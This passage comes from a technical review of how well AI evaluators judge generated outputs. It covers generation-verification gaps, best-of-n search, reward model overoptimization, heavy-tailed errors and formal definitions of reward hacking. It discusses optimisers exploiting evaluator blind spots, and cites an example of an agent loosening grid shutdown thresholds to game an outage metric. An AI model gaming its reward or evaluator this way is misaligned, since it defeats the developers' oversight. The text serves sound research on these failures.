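Song and colleagues also tested models on Sudoku, Wei's example of a puzzle that is easy to check. They used 288 four-by-four puzzles, and most models gained nothing from checking their own solutions. Qwen-2 7B got 2.1% of its attempts right, and filtering them by its own judgments changed this by less than 0.1 percentage points. The model failed to improve mainly because it judged poorly. It made 128 attempts per puzzle and wrote between two and three correct solutions on average, which a reliable checker would have picked out.

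On Sudoku, only the largest models improved. Qwen-2 72B went from 8.8% to 25.8%, a far bigger gain than any in the mathematics table. So a model can benefit greatly when solutions are easier to check than to find, as complexity theory describes, but only if it can carry out the check. Song and colleagues suggest, after seeing the results, that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pre-training and very little checked Sudoku.

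On trivia, by contrast, filtering barely helped. Qwen-2 models correctly answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with known answers, depending on model size. Filtering never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Song and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that checking can't supply a fact the model didn't learn in training.

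### Repeating the process

If judging improves a model's answers, a developer could train the model on the answers it approves and then have the improved model judge again. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for the 7-billion-parameter model as for the 72-billion-parameter one. With multiple-choice grading, which had given the 7-billion-parameter model its largest gain, the gap was near zero after one round.

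In the earlier babysitting example, the judge passed two right solutions and one wrong one. If the generator learns to write only those three, and the judge still passes all of them, filtering removes nothing and the gap is zero, even though a third of the answers are wrong.

The experiments showed signs of the same problem. After several rounds, a single answer was more likely to be right, but a large sample of answers was less likely to contain a right one. The models were losing some of their rarer solutions. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise unusual correct answers and converged on wrong ones for some questions. Part of the early improvement was also unrelated to judging. In the first round, the two smaller models gained more accuracy than the gap predicted because they had learned to write answers in the format the benchmark required.

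### Recognising facts and recalling them

The trivia result may not settle the matter for facts, because people often recognise a name they couldn't recall. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether language models do too. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten sentences stating each one. They then trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on the sentences alone. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right cure, and to reject a wrong one.

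Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. At some stages of training, a model verified answers well above chance but could produce almost none of them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while verification declined more slowly.

Verification also had a weakness when facts changed. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed traces of this on the weekly American music charts. They were less likely to reject a false claim about a song's rank if the song had held that rank in a nearby week. An evaluator with this weakness would accept answers that used to be true.

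Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The table averages results across the three kinds of fact, with the models set to low reasoning effort. The verification score is the average of the share of true statements accepted and the share of false ones rejected.

| Model | Facts recalled | Verification score | True statements accepted | False statements rejected |
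|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 78% | 56% |

All six models score higher on verification than on recall, but the two scores aren't comparable, because guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones. If a model recognises a share k of the facts and guesses on the rest, its verification score is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus one. That gives a k of 46% for GPT 5.4, which recalled 45%, and 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which recalled 65%. For every model except Nano, which did worse than guessing, k is within about four points of the share recalled.

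On average, then, these models may have recognised little that they could not also recall. This calculation is rough, and averages can hide differences between topics. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled half the scores, accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. The same formula gives a k of 68%, so on those games it recognised more than it could recall. Refusals also complicate the comparison, because some models declined to answer open questions but never declined yes-or-no ones.

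More reasoning didn't reduce false acceptances. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of true statements, up from 82%, but also 39% of false ones, up from 36%. GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 57% of false statements, up from 46%.

The wrong answers in these experiments also come from outside the model being tested. A model that can reject someone else's wrong answer may still accept its own, because whatever led it to write the answer may also lead it to approve it. That could be why Song and colleagues found no gap on trivia, although they tested different models and questions. Davidson and colleagues did not test how much a model gains by choosing among its own answers, and nobody appears to have published that measurement for a 2026 frontier model in mathematics, code or writing. Song and colleagues' models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gap in current systems is largely unknown.

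### The distance from a perfect verifier

Even a positive gap can be far smaller than it would be with a perfect verifier. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* compares several ways of choosing among 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. The first answer was right 68.4% of the time. A perfect verifier, which always picks a right answer if there is one, would reach 91.9%.

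Self-verification fell far short of that. Its four scores average 68.2% (the paper prints 66.9%, which doesn't match its own columns), slightly below taking the first answer. The reward model that ranked highest on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, reached 72.7%, achieving less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Choosing the most common answer, with no evaluator, did almost as well at 72.2%. A weighted combination of many judges and reward models reached 87.7%, so the scores of weak evaluators contain much more usable information than any one of these methods extracted.

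The perfect verifier is a demanding standard. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model that guesses will often pick the right option at least once in 100 attempts. A perfect verifier gets credit for selecting that lucky guess, even if the reasoning behind it is worthless. Some of the remaining gap between a judge and the perfect verifier therefore comes from access to the answer key, which no judge could get by reading the solutions.

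### What a positive gap proves

For a single question, we can write the gap exactly. Let w be the weight an output receives from the evaluator's score and u its true quality. The average quality after reweighting is the average of w × u divided by the average of w. Subtracting the original average of u gives

gap = covariance of w and u / average of w

where the averages run over the generator's ordinary outputs. In the babysitting example, w is 1 for a pass and 0 for a rejection. The covariance is 0.04 and the average weight is 0.6, which gives the 6.7 points we found before.

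A positive gap therefore means the evaluator's scores carry information about quality. It doesn't mean the evaluator is accurate, or that judging is easier than producing in general. A gap of zero doesn't always mean the evaluator is uninformative, because it may have already filtered out everything it can detect.

The formula also weights each output by how often the generator writes it, so rare false acceptances, like the odd solution in the earlier best-of-n example, barely affect the gap. If one answer in 10,000 were of that kind, accepting every such answer would lower the gap by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, but a large enough search would nearly always return one.

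Even milder selection shows some of this effect. In the knockout tournaments, the gain from each extra round generally shrank, which Song and colleagues attribute to surviving answers that exploit the judge's errors. When Cobbe and colleagues used the verifiers for school mathematics, accuracy rose as they drew more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then began to fall.

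## What does searching over many outputs do to an evaluator's scores?

The effect of best-of-n on quality depends on the mistakes the evaluator makes among the outputs it scores highest. If those mistakes are random noise, drawing more outputs always helps, though less than it would with a perfect evaluator. If a few bad outputs score above all the good ones, like the odd solution in the earlier example, quality collapses once the sample is large enough. Real reward models often show a mixture of these effects, with quality rising for a while and then falling as n grows.

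### Random noise

Suppose that the quality of a generator's outputs and the evaluator's scores, each measured in standard deviations from its average, are jointly normal (so each follows a bell curve) with correlation r. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves that best-of-n then achieves exactly r times the gain that a perfect evaluator would give, for every n.

Under these assumptions, the quality of any output equals r times its score plus a remainder that averages zero and is independent of the score. Best-of-n picks an output by score alone, so the remainder of that output still averages zero. Its expected quality is therefore r times its expected score, and its expected score is the average highest value among n draws from a bell curve. For a perfect evaluator, r = 1, so the expected quality equals the expected score.

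The highest of 100 draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 10,000 averages 3.85. With r = 0.5, best-of-100 improves quality by 1.25 standard deviations and best-of-10,000 by 1.93. Quality never falls as n grows, but the score becomes a worse forecast of quality because the difference between them keeps increasing.

Drawing more outputs can make up for a weak evaluator, but it takes many more draws. The highest score grows roughly as √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm, so matching a perfect evaluator's best-of-n takes about n^(1/r²) draws, or n⁴ when r = 0.5. This formula holds only for very large n. At r = 0.5, matching a perfect evaluator's best-of-10 takes about 570 draws, which is 57 times as many as the perfect evaluator needs but far fewer than the 10,000 the formula gives.

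Real evaluators can do better or worse than the model predicts. Reddy M and Karmakar tested a simple learned evaluator on a space of about ten billion small programs, where running a program reveals its true quality. The evaluator's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with quality, but with 4,096 draws it achieved only about 32% of what a perfect evaluator would have. A language-model judge with a correlation of only about 0.12 achieved 74% when choosing among 32 programs, because its coarse scores identified good programs well despite tracking quality poorly overall. In a smaller space of programs, the quality of a learned evaluator's choices peaked near 512 draws and then fell, which the kind of noise in the model cannot cause. These experiments are small, but they show that r alone doesn't predict how good the output chosen by a search will be.

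### A rare blind spot

Now suppose that one output in 10,000 is bad yet scores higher than any good output. The chance that best-of-n returns such an output is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

Suppose an evaluator misjudges one output in 10,000, on average. The chance of encountering at least one misjudged output is 0.01% for a single output, about 1% for 100 outputs, and 63% for 10,000. An accuracy test on 1,000 random outputs has a 90% chance of containing none, and finding one would lower the evaluator's measured accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. A test would need about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of including one.

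An evaluator can have a blind spot as well as ordinary noise. In the table below, the scores of ordinary outputs have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. One output in 10,000 falls in the blind spot, and these outputs are three standard deviations worse than average.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Gain in quality with noise alone | Chance of returning a blind-spot output | Gain in quality with both |
|---|---|---|---|
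| 1 | 0.00 | 0.01% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.1% | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.0% | 1.21 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 9.5% | 1.18 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 63% | −1.19 |

Quality peaks at around 350 draws. The blind spot makes almost no difference up to 100 draws, so a developer who tested only that far would see steady improvement and no warning of the collapse.

### What happens among the highest scores

The noise in the first model was mild because extreme values are very rare in a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes other kinds of noise. It models the score as true quality plus an independent error, and works out how good an output is likely to be if its score exceeds some threshold. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

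If the evaluator's errors have sufficiently light tails, raising the score threshold for selecting outputs raises their expected quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Expected quality eventually returns to the average for all outputs if the tails are heavy. A very high score can come from a good output with a large error or an ordinary output with an enormous one, and when enormous errors are common enough, nearly all the top scores come from ordinary outputs.

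A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose the starting policy has a one-in-a-trillion chance of scoring above one million. A policy that raises this chance to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to its average score, with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models, using 30,000 random sequences of tokens and 16,000 texts from a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about enormous errors, but the shape of a score distribution doesn't show whether the highest-scoring outputs are any good. A sample of 16,000 texts would contain only one or two cases of a one-in-10,000 blind spot, and their scores need not look unusual. Kwa and colleagues also note that independence, which their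 favourable result requires, seems not to hold in practice. The blind spot in the table violates it because the outputs with the largest errors are also the worst, so quality there falls below average instead of merely returning to it.

For problems with right and wrong answers, we can look at the two groups of scores separately. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, start from the fact that best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both groups follow bell curves. Let m be how much higher right answers score on average, and s how much larger the standard deviation of the wrong answers' scores is. In a small draw the averages matter most, which favours the right answers. In a large draw the spread matters most, so if s is positive the wrong answers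 eventually win. The top wrong answer catches up with the top right one at roughly

n = exp(m² / 2s²)

If right answers score one unit higher on average than wrong ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the turning point comes at about 3,000 draws. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, it comes at about seven. The formula is approximate and ignores how many of the answers are right, but it shows that the turning point depends heavily on the spread of wrong answers' scores, which benchmarks rarely report.

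Yano and colleagues show that ranking accuracy, the figure benchmarks mostly report, determines the effect of going from one draw to two. The second draw helps if a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. The effect of 1,000 draws depends instead on the top of the score distributions for right and wrong answers.

Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. That combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as the search covers more answers. In the real data, accuracy sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off. The formula for the turning point matched simulated scores well, but those scores followed the bell curves that the formula assumes.

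Accuracy can fall steeply within a few hundred outputs. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers per question, then picked the one that an openly available reward model scored highest. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%. They also tried ignoring the score and picking the most typical answer. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, then picked the answer with the smallest prediction error. This method still got 22.1% on BIG-Bench Hard with 512 answers. The reward model dates from 2023, and a stronger one would probably have remained useful over more answers.

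### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports the founding experiment on this subject. Gao and his colleagues needed far more judgments of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true quality. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

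The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The curves that fitted the gain in gold score were

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. By calculus, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = a/2b, with a gain of a²/4b, and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × d, and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

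Under best-of-n, the gain falls slowly because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 draws. It is still 0.66 at 60,000 draws and reaches zero at about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can reach such distances more easily, since each training step starts from the policy the previous step produced. In these experiments, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty on it.

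The best-of-n formula held beyond the data used to choose it. The researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6, and only then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, a divergence of about 10. The new results fitted the curve.

The noise model predicts the a term, because the average highest score in a large draw is roughly proportional to d. Noise reduces a, but it can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the b term mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

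Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. The position of the peak hardly changed with a larger policy, though only two policy sizes were tested.

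Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it. Divergence can't be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n to reach the same scores. The gold model is also an imperfect measure of quality. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge", the right answer, from ten draws, an answer about a tornado from 100, and an answer about potholes from 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge. The curves measure how far a proxy drifts from the gold model, so they don't show mistakes that the two share.

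The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested methods that train a policy directly on people's preferences between pairs of summaries. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. When the constraint on divergence was loose, most runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a curve of the best-of-n type fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

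### How much search a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simplified model. A generator has a large stock of possible responses, and the quality of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a random share p of the responses relevant. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses, and chose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. The developer may then move the policy by a divergence of at most K from a starting policy that ignores quality. Under these conditions, the gain in average quality is at most

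σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Two limits apply here, and only the smaller one has an effect. K limits how strongly the policy can select, and the logarithm limits how much information the comparisons provide about what to select.

The proof treats these limits separately. For K, the quality of the starting policy's outputs follows a bell curve, so an output at least σ√(2K) better than average has a probability of very roughly exp(−K). A policy within divergence K can make outputs that rare fairly common, but it can't do the same for much rarer ones. More exactly, a standard inequality on how far an average can move within a given divergence limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the smallest of these bounds is σ√(2K).

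The data set the other limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and carry no information about any others, so the best estimate of any other response's quality is the average. On any one prompt, about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant. Even a developer who knew the quality of all of them could do no better than choose the best, and the expected maximum of m draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 log m). Here m is 2pM + 1, with the one added for the option of choosing none of them, so the limit is σ√(2 log(2pM + 1)).

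The returns on labelling therefore diminish quickly. If every response is relevant (p = 1), the maximum gain is 3.90σ with 1,000 comparisons and 4.94σ with 100,000, an increase of about 27% for a hundred times as many labels.

Aouad and colleagues also describe a way to get close to this bound. The developer picks about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, which reveals their complete ranking. Although √(2M) is much smaller than 2M, its logarithm is still half that of 2M, so the result is within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and the number of ranked, relevant responses are large. The rate of growth is the same when the comparisons are noisy.

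This theory predicts that quality will stop improving as optimisation increases, but will not fall. In the construction, the evaluator scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons. A response that appears in no comparison gets an average score, so the policy has no reason to prefer it. Average score and average quality then agree under every policy, so excessive optimisation is wasted but does not reduce quality. This is not guaranteed for a trained network, which can assign a high score to an output unlike anything in its training data.

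To test the theory, they used the large gold model and small proxies described earlier, and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. The theory predicts that this peak grows with √(log M). The table shows how much of the variation in the peaks each curve explained for the smallest proxy, where 1 is a perfect fit.

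| Curve fitted to the peak | Exact comparisons | Noisy comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

With exact comparisons, √(log M) also fitted best for the 1.7-billion and 4-billion proxies, at 0.989 and 0.972. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish less well between log M and √(log M), which have similar shapes over this range, and with noisy comparisons log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. Under either fit, the best achievable quality grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. The experiment may overstate how well the evaluators would perform in practice, because the researchers used the gold scores to find the best n, while a developer without a gold model has to guess when to stop.

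### What a wider search costs

For a wider search to keep helping, the number of labelled comparisons M must grow at least in proportion to the number of draws n. Best-of-n produces a divergence of about log n − 1. To keep the comparisons from being the tighter limit, log(1 + 2pM) must be at least this large, so M must be at least about n/(5.4p). With the construction that compares every pair, the requirement grows with the square of n, so ten times as many draws require a hundred times as many comparisons. The table gives the figures for p = 1.

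| Outputs drawn (n) | Divergence spent | Comparisons needed, at least | Comparisons needed by the construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 18 | 690 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 184 | 68,000 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 1,800 | 6.8 million |

These numbers look small because p = 1 makes every labelled response a candidate answer to every prompt. If only one response in 1,000 is relevant, the minimum for n = 10,000 rises to 1.8 million, and the construction needs trillions.

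Samples are usually much cheaper than labels, because a sample takes a few seconds of computation while a human comparison requires someone to read two answers. Gao and colleagues used a gold model for this reason, and Yu and colleagues note that even new prompts are often much cheaper than labelled data. This seems to give the generator an advantage, since a developer can increase n tenfold by changing one number but has to pay for every additional label.

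However, labels are a one-time cost, while best-of-n needs new samples for every prompt. Suppose a sample costs a tenth of a cent, a labeled comparison costs a dollar, and one response in 1,000 is relevant. Moving from best-of-1,000 to best-of-10,000 then requires about 1.7 million more comparisons, which cost $1.7 million, and adds $9 in sampling costs per prompt. After about 184,000 prompts, the extra samples have cost more than the extra labels, so sampling could be the larger expense for a widely used system.

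Reinforcement learning changes this calculation, because the trained policy keeps what it has learned and needs only one output per prompt. The minimum number of comparisons grows as exp(K). If twice as many training steps raise the divergence K from 4 to 16, the minimum at p = 1 rises from 27 comparisons to 4.4 million. The practical requirement is lower, since much of the divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't improve the score. Even so, labelling can't keep up with exponential growth for long, so the developer has to stop training early or find a better source of information about quality.

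A larger model can supply labels cheaply, as the gold models did in both experiments. But an evaluator trained on those labels will tend to repeat the larger model's mistakes, so the problem becomes the larger model's accuracy.

The least realistic assumption behind the proportional rule is that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise, and in the experiment they improved the choice among responses to prompts they had never seen. Aouad and colleagues use p as a rough stand-in for generalisation, but nobody can measure it directly. An evaluator that learned a rule covering many responses might support a far wider search than the formula suggests. The bell-curve assumption seems to matter less, since the predicted curve still fitted even though the gold scores they examined were noticeably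 skewed.

The blind-spot model leads to a similar rule without either assumption. To keep the chance of returning a blind-spot output below 1%, such outputs must make up less than about 0.01/n of the generator's output. Confirming this with 95% confidence requires checking about 300n random outputs by hand and finding no failures. That is 30,000 outputs for best-of-100 and 3 million for best-of-10,000.

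Both rules also assume that the developer chooses what to label before searching. If blind-spot outputs receive the highest scores, searching is a good way to find them. Labeling one random output has a 0.01% chance of revealing the one-in-10,000 problem, while drawing 10,000 outputs and labeling only the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance.

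## Must an evaluator cover every way an output can fail?

In the blind-spot example, one bad output in 10,000 was enough to ruin a large search. This suggests that an evaluator has to judge every possible output correctly, or at least never pass a bad one. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The space of possible outputs is vast.
2. Developers fit a learned evaluator to a small part of it.
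3. Outside that part, some outputs are bad and still score well.
4. A strong enough optimiser finds them.

If all four hold, any kind of failure that the evaluator doesn't cover will eventually turn up in what the generator produces.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. This matters only if the evaluator's rule stops working on unfamiliar outputs. A program that checks Sudoku judges every grid correctly, including grids nobody has ever written down, because it applies a rule that works for any grid.

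Wang and colleagues give a reason to expect this. An evaluator compresses many features of an output, such as its truthfulness and tone, into one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same score. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. They call this a hypothesis, and it doesn't follow from compression alone, because an evaluator could give a low score to everything unfamiliar, as the cautious loop checker did with programs. However, the reward models whose accuracy fell under best-of-n show that some trained networks give high scores to bad unfamiliar outputs.

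### Proxies that nobody can hack

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy reward would be safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its average can never lower the average true reward. More exactly, two reward functions are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

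J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average rewards under the two functions.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, a proxy that gives one point each for the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because a set with a higher proxy score is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are together worth more to the owner.

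The first proxy also becomes hackable once the robot can randomize which rooms it cleans. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and nothing else scores 0.6 on the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores only 0.5 on the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small change of policy raises one average and lowers the other. So the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and useless ones that give every policy the same average. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the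 proxy doesn't help, because small changes are still possible there. With a finite list of policies, like the robot's eight fixed plans, other unhackable proxies always exist.

Language models sample their tokens at random, so the restrictive result applies to them. But the definition of hackable is so strict that an evaluator can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still meet it. Suppose three possible answers have true quality 1, 0.5 and 0, and an evaluator scores them 1, 0.9 and 0. A policy that always writes the middle answer scores 0.9 but has a quality of 0.5. It outscores a better policy that writes the best answer 80% of the time and the worst answer otherwise, which averages 0.8 on both score and quality. Full optimisation against this evaluator would still produce the best answer every time.

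Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. The definition also counts good behaviour that scores badly, which an optimiser is unlikely to come across. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and advise developers to train with them only in a controlled setting and to validate the policy before using it.

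Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), argue that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their choice, which is the true reward earned by a reference policy. A proxy that correlates with true reward on that policy's outputs is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. By this definition, the evaluator that gave the middling answer 0.9 is not hackable, but the one with the one-in-10,000 blind spot is. This seems closer to what a developer needs to know. The outputs the evaluator scores highest have to be good, but it doesn't have to be right about everything.

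### How much a designer has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) works out how much information about a designer's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The proxy scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. For instance, an agent rewarded for fewer recorded outages on a power grid might loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, making a large blackout more likely. A designer who foresees this can patch the proxy, but Marklund and colleagues worry that there are too many such failures to list in advance.

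They compare the agent's performance with two baselines. The status quo is the best result available to an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other baseline is the result of expertly maximising a reward function unrelated to what the designer wants, which they expect to be far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold v somewhere between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

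(1/p) × [v log(v/b) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − b))]

where the logarithms are to base 2. Here b is the average true reward from maximising an unrelated function, plus half its standard deviation. To find p, take each outcome, ask how likely a capable agent aiming for it would be to bring it about, and use the highest of these probabilities. If v = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the expression in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 million comparisons.

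The factor 1/p comes from uncertainty about what the agent will be able to do. Suppose each outcome is randomly assigned to one of a million groups, and the agent can bring about only the outcomes in one of them. The designer has to write the proxy before learning which group that is. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score, so the top-scoring outcome must be good in enough of the groups to keep the average above v. Getting the top-scoring outcomes right takes at least 2.3 bits per group on average, and information about one group doesn't help with another.

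Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for a coding agent. Describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. The formula gives figures this large only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, because the expression in brackets grows only logarithmically as they become rarer.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact maximum, and that the designer fixes the proxy in advance. It also assumes that what the designer wants is independent of what is attainable, and that the proxy carries no information about the environment beyond what the true reward provides. This last assumption is doubtful for a reward model built from a language model trained on a great deal of text about the world.

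The strongest assumption is that each outcome's value is independent of every other's. For a model that answers prompts, an outcome is a prompt together with a reply, so the assumption would mean that learning what makes a good reply to one prompt does not help in judging replies to the next. Real reward models do apply some of what they learn to new prompts, as the small proxies in Aouad and colleagues' experiment did.

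Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to an evaluator that generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes and not at all between them. Then p is the chance that the agent can reach a given group. They argue that p would stay tiny, assuming similar outcomes are about equally attainable. But if the agent could almost always reach a single broad group of equally good outcomes, p would be close to one and the bound would drop to a few bits. For an agent running a power grid, "the lights stay on and nothing else changes" might be such a group, unless outcomes fitting this description differ in ways the designer would care about. So the theorem shows how bad things get if evaluators generalise poorly, but it doesn't establish how well they generalise.

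Their companion result concerns a limited agent that starts from a mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximises λ times the proxy minus the KL divergence from that mixture. Here λ plays the role of 1/β in the earlier formula. No matter how few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy and positive λ for which the agent beats the status quo. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the uninformed policies differ in how well they would actually perform.

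A very small λ changes the average true reward by about λ times the covariance between the proxy and the true reward across the starting policies, so any positive correlation is enough for some improvement. This is the same covariance that made the generation-verification gap positive. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement or a way to find the right λ.

### Outputs within reach

An evaluator needs to cover only the failures that the generator can produce and that training would reinforce, because misjudging an output does no harm if the generator never produces it. Limiting optimisation pressure leaves fewer such failures. If scores lie between 0 and 1, training to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the probability of any kind of output by at most exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, so a mistake that the starting model makes once in a billion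 outputs stays rarer than one in 45,000. At β = 0.05 the limit is about 485 million, and the same mistake could make up about a third of all outputs after the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

The limit applies equally to rare good outputs, so a brilliant solution that the starting model finds once in a billion attempts stays rare at β = 0.1. The limit holds only if scores are bounded, because the heavy-tailed rewards that Kwa and colleagues analysed can be large enough to overcome any fixed β.

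The rarity of a mistake at the start of training also offers less protection when the policy can approach the mistake gradually. If each small step towards it raises the score, training reinforces each step, so the policy doesn't have to produce the full mistake by chance.

### False acceptances and false rejections

An evaluator can also reject whatever it is unsure about, as Christiano proposed. This helps if wrongly rejecting a good output does less harm than wrongly accepting a bad one. In training, a false acceptance reinforces the mistake, while a false rejection only discourages one good output, and training can still reinforce other good outputs.

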